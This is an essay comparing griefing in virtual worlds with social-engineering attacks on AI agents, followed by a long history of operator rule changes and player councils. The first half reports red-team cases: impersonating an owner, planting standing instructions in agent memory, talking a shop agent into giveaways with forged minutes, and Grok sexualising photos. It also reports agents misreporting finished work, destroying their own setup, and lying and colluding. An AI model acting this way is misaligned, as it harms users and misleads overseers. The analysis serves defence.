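An agent with tools turns ordinary sentences into actions, so a person who wants to disrupt it for others can try to talk it into doing harm. The griefer who took down *Second Life* had to write a script, and the mobs in VRChat relied on having many people, but Colin used up the birdwatchers' budget just by asking for things.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how people tried this. In February 2026 the researchers ran six OpenClaw agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one Discord server and used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira shared another and used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own computer in the cloud, an email account and a memory stored in text files. It could run any command on that computer and rewrite any of its files, including its instructions. Each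 agent had an owner who had set it up and controlled its permissions, as Marta does for the birdwatchers.

For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents, mostly by talking to them on Discord or by email. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, one of them from after the two weeks, and five failed attempts. They were looking for what could go wrong and did not measure how often it did. One agent, Ash, appears in seven of the eleven cases, so the cases are also a poor guide to which model is safer.

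### Obeying whoever asked

Researchers who didn't own an agent could often just tell it what to do. The agents Doug and Mira listed files, moved them and ran commands for these researchers, even when the requests had no obvious purpose. After one researcher accused another agent, Ash, of a privacy breach and said that time was running out, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. The agents mainly refused requests that looked obviously harmful.

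The researchers planted an invented Social Security number, bank account and medical details in the mailbox of Jarvis's owner. Jarvis refused to reveal the number when someone asked for it directly, but handed over the whole email that contained it. Players on Koster's MUDs got around restrictions in a similar way. When they couldn't attack an enemy, they healed the monster he was fighting. A game designer can block healing too, because a game has a limited list of commands, but people can phrase a request to an agent in endless ways.

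Researchers also wasted the agents' resources with harmless-looking requests. One asked Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), roughly the length of a short novel. Those tokens cost little, but the exchange had no set end. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the job was done. Another researcher sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after ten of them.

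*Second Life*'s spheres overwhelmed its servers in much the same way, but far faster, because they multiplied. Each message between Ash and Flux produced only one reply. If every agent had passed each message to two others, the traffic would have doubled at every step.

Users can also lose service when nobody is attacking. Quinn's replies on politically sensitive subjects, including the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to Kimi's provider.

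### Pretending to be the owner

One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, it noticed that the account's permanent ID was still the same and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation, and it accepted the name. Ash deleted the files holding its memory and instructions, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access.

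After the two weeks, another researcher used this trick to tell Ash that a named man was planning violence. The emergency was made up, but Ash sent the accusation to its whole mailing list, and worried recipients wrote back within minutes. Griefers in *Dota 2* needed several false reports to silence an innocent player, whereas Ash acted on one and spread the accusation itself.

Doug and Mira did better when a researcher emailed them a similar story, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had stolen his accounts. Both rightly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and each treated the other's agreement as further evidence. This method would have given the same answer if the accounts really had been stolen.

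### Overreactions and false reports

Ash did the most disproportionate damage while trying to keep a secret. A researcher emailed it a fictional password, then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash proposed resetting its entire email setup, asked for confirmation and went ahead. Its owner had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email in the online mailbox.

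A confirmation step should have prevented this. Ash asked for confirmation twice, but it asked the person who wanted the email deleted, who had nothing to lose, when it should have asked the owner.

In another case, Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, with good reason, then rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash removed all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed what it had removed and eventually agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete its memory file altogether. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute anybody and kept answering whoever spoke to it next. When its owner finally told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, Ash agreed at once to stay.

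Shapira and colleagues suspect that training a model to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. The researcher could keep demanding more in return for forgiveness because Ash could not judge when it had done enough. People who had no part in the quarrel nearly lost the agent, much as Habbo's teenagers lost their swimming pool.

### Instructions that outlast the conversation

A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit it, and he added "holidays" when agents were supposed to behave in particular ways. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also removed several people from the server, following a list of banned members that he had added. Without anyone asking, it sent Jarvis the link and explained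 what the document was for.

A script in *Second Life* could likewise keep working after its maker had left, but the software could trace a family of objects back to the original. The rules Ash planted were mixed in with other sentences, and nothing reliably showed whose interests they served. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) notes that when several users share a memory, a single write can influence many later tasks. The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests for this effect by inserting one poisoned item into a tool's result in a single session, then following the agent through later tasks, including unrelated ones that use the same memory.

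As with the hospital database, a shared memory can cause harm even when nobody has planted anything in it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent records one member's preferred methods for crystallography. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals that member's unpublished ideas.

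Agents can pass on both good and bad practices through the same channels. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. It also noticed that a researcher had been asking both of them for the same access to files, and warned Mira, which had complied. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy. But an agent that accepts advice from others can also accept a planted rule. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation that came much closer to grey goo than anything the twenty researchers achieved. In it, an "infectious jailbreak", an input that gets models to ignore their restrictions, spread through random paired chats among as many as a million agents.

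### What the agents resisted

The attacks that looked most like hacking failed. One researcher hid instructions in encoded text and in a picture, invented system settings, and tried more than 14 variations on fake marks of authority. The agent recognised every attempt. Another agent refused to forge the sender of an email, whatever reason the researcher gave. Jarvis, which had leaked its owner's emails, would not alter them, though it had access to the files that stored them.

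The successful attacks mostly used urgency, complaints, impersonation and requests that sounded routine. In virtual worlds, by contrast, griefers had to find something the software failed to prevent. A Minecraft land claim checks who owns a plot, and persuasion can't change the result. The attacks that failed on AI agents don't give much reason for confidence, though, because several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded by opening a private channel.

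### Talking a shopkeeper into losses

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff used Slack to persuade the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to issue discount codes, which other customers then used to lower their own prices. It also gave away items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

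Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to oversee Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than adding a manager.

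Seymour nearly lost its job as manager before it started. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company backed one option. Claudius believed the claim, then confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Anthropic had to overrule Claudius.

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal put Claudius in its newsroom for three weeks. Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One convinced Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a day of free goods. Another cited a company rule he had made up and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper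 later returned the PlayStation.

A second version with Seymour in charge held out for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's authority. Seymour accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the amount of conversation might have made Claudius lose track of its goals. That would fit the results from Muses-Bench, where many models protected secrets less well as conversations went on.

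The trial is weak evidence about how colleagues would treat an agent that did their payroll, because the journalists were playing, a company had invited them to find flaws, and nobody needed the shop. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it sells. Still, people seem to try to fool agents even when nobody has invited them to. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), people at every site tried to fool its agents several times on most days, though the sites included AI companies, whose staff are unusually interested in such things.

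Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, and PBS's *The barista is human* covers a café in Sweden run by another agent, called Mona. The agents' generosity may not last, and an agent that customers can't talk into losses may still treat them badly. According to PBS, an agent in one of Andon Labs' vending simulations promised customers refunds that it never paid. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 made high profits in another simulation by lying and colluding.

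### Grok in public threads

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after users got it to post racist abuse. Grok, the chatbot built into X, harmed particular people more directly. From late December 2025, users replied to photographs of real women and children and asked Grok to sexualise them, and Grok posted the results in public.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which used a different method and also counted sexualised images of men and children, estimated just over three million.

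Mr. Bungle had done much the same to other players' characters, but he needed a special program, and a veteran player could cage him. Anyone on X could use Grok, and nobody had to deceive it. The people in the photographs had never asked it for anything. Banning a few offenders would probably have done little because so many people were involved. AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms, examined 20,000 images that Grok made at the end of December. It found that about half showed people in minimal clothing and that the 20,000 images came from 8,500 different users.

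On 8 January X restricted image requests to paying users, and the following week it said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13–14 January the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 percent. But Grok's own app and website still produced far more explicit images. According to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*, 29 percent of the sexualised images of minors that the Center had identified were still public on 15 January.

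### Would logs, rollback and limits in code have helped?

The table applies rollback and limits in code to the main incidents. Only X is known to have tried its limit in practice.

| Incident | What a rollback could restore | A limit that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor takes over Ash | Deleted files and settings | Software checks the account's ID before any administrative command |
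| Jarvis leaks emails | Nothing | Software keeps the owner's mail out of other people's conversations |
| Ash and Flux talk for nine days | Nothing of value | A cap on automatic replies |
| Planted constitution | Memory and server membership | Only the owner can add standing instructions |
| Claudius gives away stock | Prices, but not the goods | A minimum price set in the checkout |
| Grok sexualises photographs | Nothing, once people have copied the images | A block on such edits, on X and everywhere else |

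Rollback helps less here than in Minecraft because many of the agents' actions had effects outside the system. An owner can restore Ash's files, which seem to have been under version control (software that keeps every earlier version), but can't recall an accusation that has reached a whole mailing list.

Even inside the system, removing a planted memory is harder than rebuilding a missing wall. If the birdwatchers' assistant records who wrote each entry, Marta can find and delete Colin's false starting time for Saturday's walk. But the assistant may already have copied the time into a reminder, a summary and Ines's calendar, and Marta would need to trace those too. The log must also come from the software rather than from the agent, because Ash's own account of what it had done was wrong when it mattered most.

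A limit in code works only if it covers the action that causes the harm. Claudius could spend no more than $80 on a purchase without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. A PlayStation costs several times that, so a person presumably approved the one Claudius bought. The limit on purchases also did not stop Claudius from setting prices at zero.

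Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into an agent's instructions. This would help, but the model would still have to apply those instructions, and it receives them along with everyone's messages as one stream of text. The researchers think models' inability to reliably tell the two apart may be a basic limitation of current designs. A check that runs outside the model, before a command takes effect, avoids this problem.

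But checking identities wouldn't stop Colin, who is a member and entitled to use the group's assistant. Marta would have to limit what each member can do. If she divided the monthly $40 equally, Colin could waste only $6.67. But then Hugh couldn't order a $20 analysis that everybody wanted unless at least two other members gave him their shares.

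## What happened when operators changed the rules of a world?

If Marta divided the $40 equally, she would change the rules for everybody because of Colin. Operators of virtual worlds made such changes all the time, and users mostly grumbled and adapted. But occasionally a change wiped out things people had spent years building.

### Why operators keep the power to change anything

In *Virtual Worldliness* (2006), Bartle defends an almost unlimited power for designers to change a world's rules. Suppose a game has warriors and paladins, who are identical except that paladins fight evil monsters better. Most players choose paladins, and evil monsters run short, so the designer makes paladins weaker against everything else. The change improves the game but gives both groups a grievance. Hardly any paladins fought anything else, but some complain that they have lost the option and might have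 chosen differently three months ago. Existing warriors complain about the competition because more people now play warriors.

Bartle then imagines a player who buys a rare sword for $500 the day before the designer adds a thousand more. If a court awarded this player compensation, anyone harmed by another change could sue too. Designers would have to stop making changes, the world would stagnate and the sword would lose its value anyway. People might also exploit a promise of compensation. One MUD player named a character Vampire so that Bartle would have to pay him before adding a vampire to the game, but Bartle didn't pay.

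Bartle also wants operators to be free to undo gains that players made without breaking any rule. An update might let axes cut down trees, which pleases the designer, but also let one magic axe cut through treasury walls. Only the designer can say which effect is a mistake.

This is a good argument for letting operators change the rules, but a weaker one for letting them do so without notice or refunds. A company can refund last month's fee and still change the rules, and Bartle himself thinks a wise designer explains a change beforehand and listens to objections.

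In *Play of State* (2004), the historian Timothy Burke compares a virtual world's developer to a state, except that a developer can write its laws in the same code that decides how far an arrow flies. A change to that code can therefore be both a legal rule and a physical law of the world. Burke notes that everyone benefits when a developer stops the servers crashing, but most other changes help some players and hurt others. He calls the developer an "unstable hybrid of deity, absolutist monarch, indifferent bureaucrat and responsive liberal government". Players can't overthrow the developer, but they can cancel their accounts together, as many *EVE Online* players threatened to do in 2011.

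Bartle thinks the developer of a virtual world is more like a god than a government. In *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments* (2006), he argues that players can't depose a developer and that a developer can't give up its power, because it must still choose whether to carry out the players' wishes. LambdaMOO's wizards had already discovered that they couldn't give up theirs.

Linden Lab could take a user's land by editing a database, and its terms let it do so for any reason. In *Virtual World Feudalism* (2009), the law professor James Grimmelmann looked for a middle course between this power and full property rights for users, which he thought would leave operators helpless against abusive users. He wanted courts to check only whether an operator had followed fair procedures in important individual cases.

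### Second Life's tax revolt

*Second Life*'s servers could hold a limited number of objects, so Linden Lab at first rationed them by taxing land and objects in Linden dollars, the world's currency. It also charged a flat monthly fee in real money and paid users a weekly stipend. In January 2003, Linden Lab's *Economy Update* announced a revision that would help most users but make some kinds of content more expensive. Cory Ondrejka (2004), a vice president at the company, later admitted that the taxes had to be "insanely high" to work and that very few users could build anything large.

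Americana, a group of large-scale builders, made replicas of American landmarks. In the summer of 2003, according to a book quoted in Schultz's *The Top 20 Controversies and Scandals*, its members dropped giant tea crates around the virtual world, set fire to their own landmarks and marched with muskets and signs reading "Born Free: Taxed to Death". They argued that the tax system should favour them because everyone benefited from their buildings.

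Randy Farmer, one of Habitat's developers, had tested *Second Life* and worked on it as a contractor. In a message from that September, reposted as *Archive Repost* (2007), he called the revolt "much ado about nothing". Most users hadn't noticed it until the company's newsletter covered it, and the protesters had paid tax on their tea crates. Farmer thought argument worked better than protest. When his airship kept getting stuck above other people's land, he posted a well-reasoned complaint, and Linden Lab fixed the problem in the next version.

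Linden Lab first responded with an October update that made taxes harder to evade, which doomed Americana, according to Engadget's *The Virtual Whirl* (2010). On 14 November the company announced that users would keep the intellectual property in whatever they made (Creative Commons' *Second Life Residents To Own Digital Creations*). In December it abolished the taxes.

Under the new system, users paid for land, and the area they held determined how many objects they could keep on it. A region covered 65,536 square metres and could hold 15,000 building blocks. Existing users received the right to 1,024 square metres, according to Bit Phaeton's *Unofficial 1.2 FAQ* (2003). That is a sixty-fourth of a region, enough for about 234 blocks.

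The new limits solved a problem with the taxes, which had let a rich user with a tiny plot fill most of a region and leave the neighbours unable to build. In a discussion of Slashdot's *Second Life MMO Update Creates Virtual Eviction Notices*, one user gave the example of a giant toilet made of 9,000 blocks. But the limits also forced anyone who had already built densely to buy more land or take things down. Linden Lab acknowledged "drastic changes" for some of its most creative users.

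In *Anger about pricing* (2003), the user Cristiano Midnight described a friend who had two well-known builds on a sixteenth of a region. She had found a way to afford $25 a month for the land, then learned that she would also owe a $9.95 subscription. Together these came to more than twice what she had been paying. Users could pay for land in Linden dollars instead, but another user calculated that her monthly cost would rise from 16,000 to 80,000. Several users threatened to leave.

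Linden Lab could hardly afford to be generous. Engadget reports that it was in severe financial trouble in 2003, dismissed many of its staff and sold lifetime memberships to stay open. Ondrejka says that the new system brought rapid growth and better creations, and that builders had demanded a way to work on a larger scale, even if they had to pay more. The new system gave them that, but it left people like Cristiano's friend, who had time and talent but little money, worse off.

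The new ownership rules didn't fully protect users, who could own the design of a castle and still have nowhere to put it, much as the author of a web page can't make anyone host it. In 2007 Linden Lab stopped describing Second Life as "owned by its residents" (Engadget's *Imagined, but not owned*). By 2009, under its terms, the company owned each account and its data, whatever rights the user had in the content (Engadget's *Property, Second Life, backups and you*).

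### The gambling ban

On 25 July 2007 Linden Lab banned betting on games of chance and on sport. The ban took effect immediately, and Linden Lab's *Policy Regarding Wagering in Second Life* ruled out reimbursement.

Casino owners lost their businesses, and their staff lost their jobs. One user, Anuj, had just paid about 25,000 Linden dollars (roughly $93 at the time) for a poker table. "My poker table is now useless," he told D'Monte and Joshi for *Trouble in Second Life*.

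Users mostly protested on the forums, where many accepted the ban but objected to the lack of notice. In *Gambling Ban* (2007), Bruno Buckenburger, a former owner of four casinos, replied that he had expected the ban for six months. LinuxInsider reported that Linden Lab had stopped accepting casino advertisements in April. Buckenburger complained instead that bingo-like games of chance were still running.

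Linden Lab cited the law and credit card companies' rules as reasons for the ban. According to another instalment of Engadget's *The Virtual Whirl* (2010), the company had invited the FBI to look around and the agents had raised no concerns, though many people believed that an FBI investigation had forced the ban. A company that suspects its servers are hosting illegal gambling can't easily promise casinos another month. Even so, Linden Lab could have told them in April that a ban was likely, which would have given people like Anuj a reason not to buy poker tables.

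Second Life users exchanged about $2 million a day before the gambling ban and about $1 million after it, according to the Associated Press' *'Second life' shows how to withstand a crisis* (2007). Linden Lab's finance chief, John Zdanowski, said the drop exaggerated gambling's importance, because gamblers pass the same money back and forth many times. MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007) put the loss at about 5 percent of the economy. As gamblers cashed out, Linden Lab stopped selling new Linden dollars, and the exchange rate held at around 270 to the US dollar.

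In August, *Second Life*'s largest bank, Ginko Financial, froze withdrawals and blamed a panic set off by the ban. *Second Life banking closure* (Lichty, 2007), which reposts an article from The Age, reports that Ginko had offered 44 percent annual interest and claimed to hold $700,000 in 18,000 accounts. Critics had long called Ginko a scam, so the ban may only have hastened its collapse. Linden Lab then banned unlicensed banks too, this time giving two weeks' notice before the policy took effect on 22 January 2008.

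### The redesign of Star Wars Galaxies

Players of *Star Wars Galaxies* could make a living as tailors, animal trainers or shopkeepers, and could also found their own cities. On 3 November 2005, Sony Online Entertainment and LucasArts announced a redesign that would replace the game's 34 professions with nine and make combat faster. The redesign went live on 15 November and removed tame creatures, which ended the trades of the players who bred and trained them.

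The sociologist Emily LaBeff had played the game at least 30 hours a week for two and a half years, according to *Revamped 'Star Wars' game leaves old players grieving* (The New York Times, 2005). Carolyn Hocke, who had been mayor of a city and owned a shopping mall in the game, said in *Star Wars Fans Flee Net Galaxy* (Kohler, 2005) that the people she knew had gone and that "cities are ghost towns".

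Players complained on the forums and to newspapers, and many cancelled their subscriptions. According to Engadget's *A Star Wars Galaxies history lesson* (2008), the most committed members of the community left first, followed by deputy mayors and guild officers, and then other players drifted away because the people who had connected them were gone.

The companies had also just released an expansion that promised improvements to professions they were about to abolish. John Smedley, the head of Sony Online, apologised on Slashdot for how the company had communicated and offered refunds to everyone who had bought the expansion before the announcement. Players had until 1 December to request one (GameSpot's *Trials of Obi-Wan refunds offered*).

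The operators had serious reasons for the redesign. A former designer recalled in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Ex-Star Wars Galaxy Designer Talks NGE* that the game had about 200,000 subscribers and was losing around 10,000 a month. It had also attracted only a tiny fraction of *Star Wars* fans. The Escapist quoted one Sony executive as admitting, "We knew we were going to sacrifice some players." The former designer still thought the new controls were right but called the redesign as a whole a huge mistake. He said players had only two weeks' notice because the team hadn't decided until then.

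*So What Happened to Star Wars Galaxies?* (Jenkins, 2006) reports that Koster, who had led the original design, thought many of the game's later problems came from not asking players before making changes. The game survived the redesign and stayed open until its licence ended in December 2011, though nobody can know how the old version would have done.

### Minecraft's two disputes

Minecraft's terms had long restricted how server administrators could make money from the game, but the publisher, Mojang, had rarely enforced them. In June 2014 Mojang said administrators could charge for entry, accept donations and sell decorative items, but could no longer sell advantages such as better swords. It gave them until 1 August to comply.

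Administrators who paid for their servers by selling advantages lost that income, and some of their players lost powers they had bought. Many of them attacked Mojang online, and much of their anger was aimed at Minecraft's creator, Markus Persson. Persson replied that parents had been writing to ask for refunds of money their children had spent on servers that Mojang did not control. Mojang kept the limits, and in 2016 it began using software to block servers that broke them. Players who had never been able to afford the advantages presumably gained, but they had less reason to post about the change.

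The second dispute was over who could punish a player. In July 2022 an update let players report chat messages to Mojang, which was owned by Microsoft. Mojang's moderators could then ban an offender from all online play, including on privately run servers. Administrators who had always governed their own chat objected that these moderators wouldn't know their customs, and players feared false reports. Mojang answered that people would review the reports, and it kept the system. Some players then wrote add-ons that removed the digital signatures that reporting depended on. Mojang had a reason to act centrally, because an abuser banned from one server can join another. But the change took away some of the administrators' independence, and a refund could not have made up for that.

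### How an improvement can leave a world worse off

In each of these disputes, people had invested money, skill or friendships on the assumption that the old rules would last. A change can make the average user better off and still badly hurt those who invested most. Suppose it gives 95 users an extra hour of enjoyment a week and takes 15 hours from each of five others. The total rises by 20 hours. But if those five ran the shops and events that the others came for, and they leave, the others lose too. If each of the 95 loses half of the extra hour, the total ends up 27.5 hours lower than before the change. This seems to be what happened to Hocke's neighbours.

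Investment also affects who leaves. Someone with a large house in *Second Life* has more to lose by quitting than a newcomer, so the operator can ask more of them. But an operator that destroys the investment removes that reason to stay. Linden Lab charged its builders more for what they had, and *Second Life* grew. Sony abolished the professions that its most committed players had spent years mastering, and those players were the first to leave. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained of a similar loss when OpenAI retired the model.

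Operators often reply that the protesters are a noisy minority, and sometimes they are right. One user in the Slashdot discussion thought that only about 5 percent of *Second Life*'s users would lose space. Burke warns that an organised group can dominate a forum and mislead a developer about what players want. But Sony was counting on people who didn't yet play its game and so couldn't tell it whether they would join. De Zwart (2009), in *Piracy vs. Control*, sees this as a common tension, in which operators pursue as many current or potential users as possible, to the detriment of the early ones.

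### What notice, compensation and old versions achieved

| Change | Notice | What the operator offered |
|---|---|---|
| *Second Life*'s land system | About two weeks, then three more to choose what to keep | Linden dollars for lost value, and some land |
| *Second Life*'s gambling ban | None, though casino advertising had ended in April | Nothing |
| *Star Wars Galaxies* redesign | 12 days | A refund for the expansion |
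| Minecraft's limits on sales | About seven weeks | Permission to sell decorative items |
| Minecraft's chat reporting | About a month, through test versions | Review of reports by people |

Advance notice helped when users could act on it. In *Summary of discussions and updates on 1.2*, Linden Lab's founder, posting as Philip Linden (2003), promised each user an email listing their land and fees, and told them not to start deleting things. This reassured many users, though one said the details should have been in the first announcement. Users became angry again two days later, when the prices in Linden dollars came out. An animal trainer in *Star Wars Galaxies* could do much less with 12 days' notice, because the new version of the game had no such profession.

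Compensation worked best for things with a price. Linden Lab (2003) paid users for land and objects they could no longer return for money under the new system. Sony could refund an expansion, but it could not repay Hocke for her city.

Operators can also let existing users keep their old terms. When Linden Lab raised the monthly fee for private islands from $195 to $295, it exempted islands that people already owned, according to The Escapist's *Second Life Land Price Restructured*. This is unfair to newcomers, but neighbours can pay different fees without getting in each other's way. Operators can't make the same exemption for combat rules, because players fighting the same monster have to share them.

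To preserve a world's old rules, somebody has to run a separate copy of it. Jagex reopened a 2007 version of *RuneScape* in 2013 and later let its players vote on changes. Fans of *Star Wars Galaxies* rebuilt the original game in an unofficial project, SWGEmu. SWGEmu players got their old professions back, but they had to start again with new characters, and many of their friends had moved on. If Sony had kept an old server running from the day of the redesign, Hocke's city might have survived with its residents. But Sony would have had to maintain two games and split an already shrinking population between them.

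## Did elected councils and player votes restrain operators?

Koster blamed many of *Star Wars Galaxies*' later problems on a failure to ask players before changing the game. Two other companies have regularly consulted their players. CCP Games, the Icelandic operator of the space game *EVE Online*, has let players elect an advisory council since 2008. The council sees CCP's plans early but can't block them. Jagex polls players on most new content for *Old School RuneScape*, and they can block a proposal only if Jagex puts it to a vote.

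### A cheating developer

*EVE Online*'s players form alliances, some with thousands of members, that fight over territory. CCP, the game's operator, lets them treat each other almost as badly as they like. In February 2009 a director of Band of Brothers, then arguably the strongest alliance, disbanded it and defected to its rival GoonSwarm with money and equipment. De Zwart explains that CCP didn't intervene because this broke no rules. Players will tolerate such treachery only if they think the operator is neutral, and in 2007 they had reason to doubt that CCP was.

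That February, a CCP developer who also played in Band of Brothers admitted to improperly obtaining six blueprints, which let their owner manufacture particular ships and ammunition. In *On Recent Allegations* (CCP t20, 2007), the developer denied the wider charges, including that staff had passed information to alliances. The same day, CCP's chief executive, Hilmar Pétursson, conceded in *The Commitment* (CCP Hellmar, 2007) that CCP had uncovered the case the previous summer and been unusually lenient, since it normally fired staff who cheated. CCP had since set up an internal affairs team to audit developers' activity, but developers would continue to play the game.

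Players made new accusations in May. CCP's investigators answered within four days in *IA investigation update* (CCP Arkanon, 2007), but they worked for the company under suspicion. In June, CCP said players would elect an oversight committee that could visit its offices and "audit" its operations, according to Terra Nova (2007).

In *Eve democratic?*, Koster doubted that players flown to Iceland could detect staff corruption, because the evidence is in the logs, which an internal team is better placed to read. He suspected that the trip would mainly make them like the company more. He wanted representatives from every part of the player population to approve each change before it went into the game. A reader who designed games objected that players don't see all the problems a change can cause. Koster replied that players can at least be relied on to look after their own interests, so a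 sufficiently varied group would come closer to a good answer.

CCP gave its player council no power to audit the company or veto its decisions. In the launch announcement, *The Council of Stellar Management*, CCP called the council a "conduit" for players' comments and said it had stopped describing the council as democracy because the word meant too many things. In another post, which a reader quoted under Koster's *Eve Online's great experiment*, CCP stressed that the council would have no "formal power".

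### What members can do

The first councils had nine members, who served six months. Players proposed topics on a forum, the council voted on which to take to CCP, and CCP had to answer as many as it could in person.

The council now has twelve members, who serve for about a year. Under the current rules, set out in CCP Games' *The Council of Stellar Management*, players elect ten members and CCP picks the other two from the candidates who finished in the top 20. CCP shows members its plans, asks for their views on unfinished features and pays for a five-day meeting in Iceland. In return, members sign a confidentiality agreement and promise not to profit in the game from what they learn. CCP can dismiss members who break these commitments.

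Confidentiality lets CCP get advice before it commits to a design. But voters can't find out what their representatives argued for in private, which makes it hard to hold those representatives to account. CCP also judges alleged leaks itself. In 2019 it permanently banned an elected member, Schoeneman, for passing on confidential information, which he denied doing. PC Gamer's *The real-life lobbyist who was banned from EVE Online for corruption proven innocent* reports that he was innocent.

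### How alliances turned votes into seats

In the first election for EVE Online's player council, the CSM, 11 percent of eligible accounts voted (24,651 of 222,422), according to CCP Games. Turnout fell to 7.4 percent in the fourth election and rose to 12.7 percent in the fifth. Engadget's *EVE Online's fifth CSM election results are in* (2010) notes that newer players were much less likely to vote. These figures count accounts, and one person can pay for several. *Timeline for CSM 14 Election* explains that free accounts can't vote because people could create them in bulk to swing the result.

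With so few people voting, an alliance that could get its members to vote had a large advantage. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reports that organised voting won several seats for leading figures in territorial warfare. But the early voting system wasted many of an alliance's votes. Each account chose one candidate, and the candidates with the most votes won. In 2012 GoonSwarm's leader, Alexander Gianturco, received 10,058 votes, although 1,282 were enough to win the last of the 14 seats (CCP Games' *CSM 7*). If Gianturco's supporters had divided their votes equally among four candidates, and nobody else had voted differently, all four would have won.

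Since 2013, voters have ranked candidates instead. Candidates who reach a set quota of votes are elected, and their surplus votes pass to those voters' next choices. When no remaining candidate has reached the quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out and those votes pass on too. An alliance no longer has to split its vote by hand because it can give all its members the same list.

In the election that ended on 3 November 2026, players cast 32,675 votes for ten seats. The usual quota is the number of votes divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded up, which gives 2,971. *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives* (wilhelm2451, 2026) reports that 6,470 accounts used the list recommended by the Goonswarm alliance, enough to elect two members with 528 votes left over. Two Goonswarm candidates won in the first round, and a third won 21 rounds later with the help of votes transferred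 from eliminated candidates. The accounts that used the list cast about a fifth of the votes, and Goonswarm won three of the ten elected seats.

Goonswarm had therefore gained somewhat more than its share but had not taken over the council. Members of the big territorial alliances won six of the ten seats, and the other four went to players from other parts of the game. wilhelm2451, who belongs to Goonswarm, thought this spread was unusually even. Transferable votes also help smaller groups, whose supporters can unite behind whichever of their candidates survives, but not the many players who don't vote.

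### The $70 monocle

In June 2011 CCP released Incarna, an expansion to EVE Online that let players walk around a small room and buy clothes for their characters. A shirt cost around $40 and a monocle $70, on top of the $15 monthly fee, according to PC Gamer's *How greedy microtransactions sparked EVE Online's disastrous Summer of Rage*, an extract from Andrew Groen's history of the game. Somebody then leaked a staff newsletter headed "Greed is good?", which discussed selling virtual goods, and players began to fear that CCP would sell better ships and ammunition next.

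Pétursson emailed his staff that it was time to look at what players did "and less of what they say". He was pleased that the shop had sold 52 monocles in 40 hours, which would have brought in about $3,640. The email also leaked. Thousands of players flew to the main trading hub and fired at an indestructible statue, and players cancelled thousands of accounts.

CCP flew the council to Reykjavik for an emergency meeting on 30 June and 1 July. Afterwards, in statements reproduced in *Accord reached at CCP's special summit* (CCP Navigator, 2011), CCP said it would sell only decorative items in the shop and had never planned anything else. It also promised to bring back a popular view of players' ships that Incarna had removed, and to keep showing the council its business plans. Members had seen those plans under the confidentiality agreement and agreed that the plans gave paying customers no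 unfair advantage.

Players no longer believed what CCP told them, but the council members they had elected could help the company by looking at its secret plans and vouching for them. It is less clear whether this reassured many players, since protesters were still at the statue when the statements came out.

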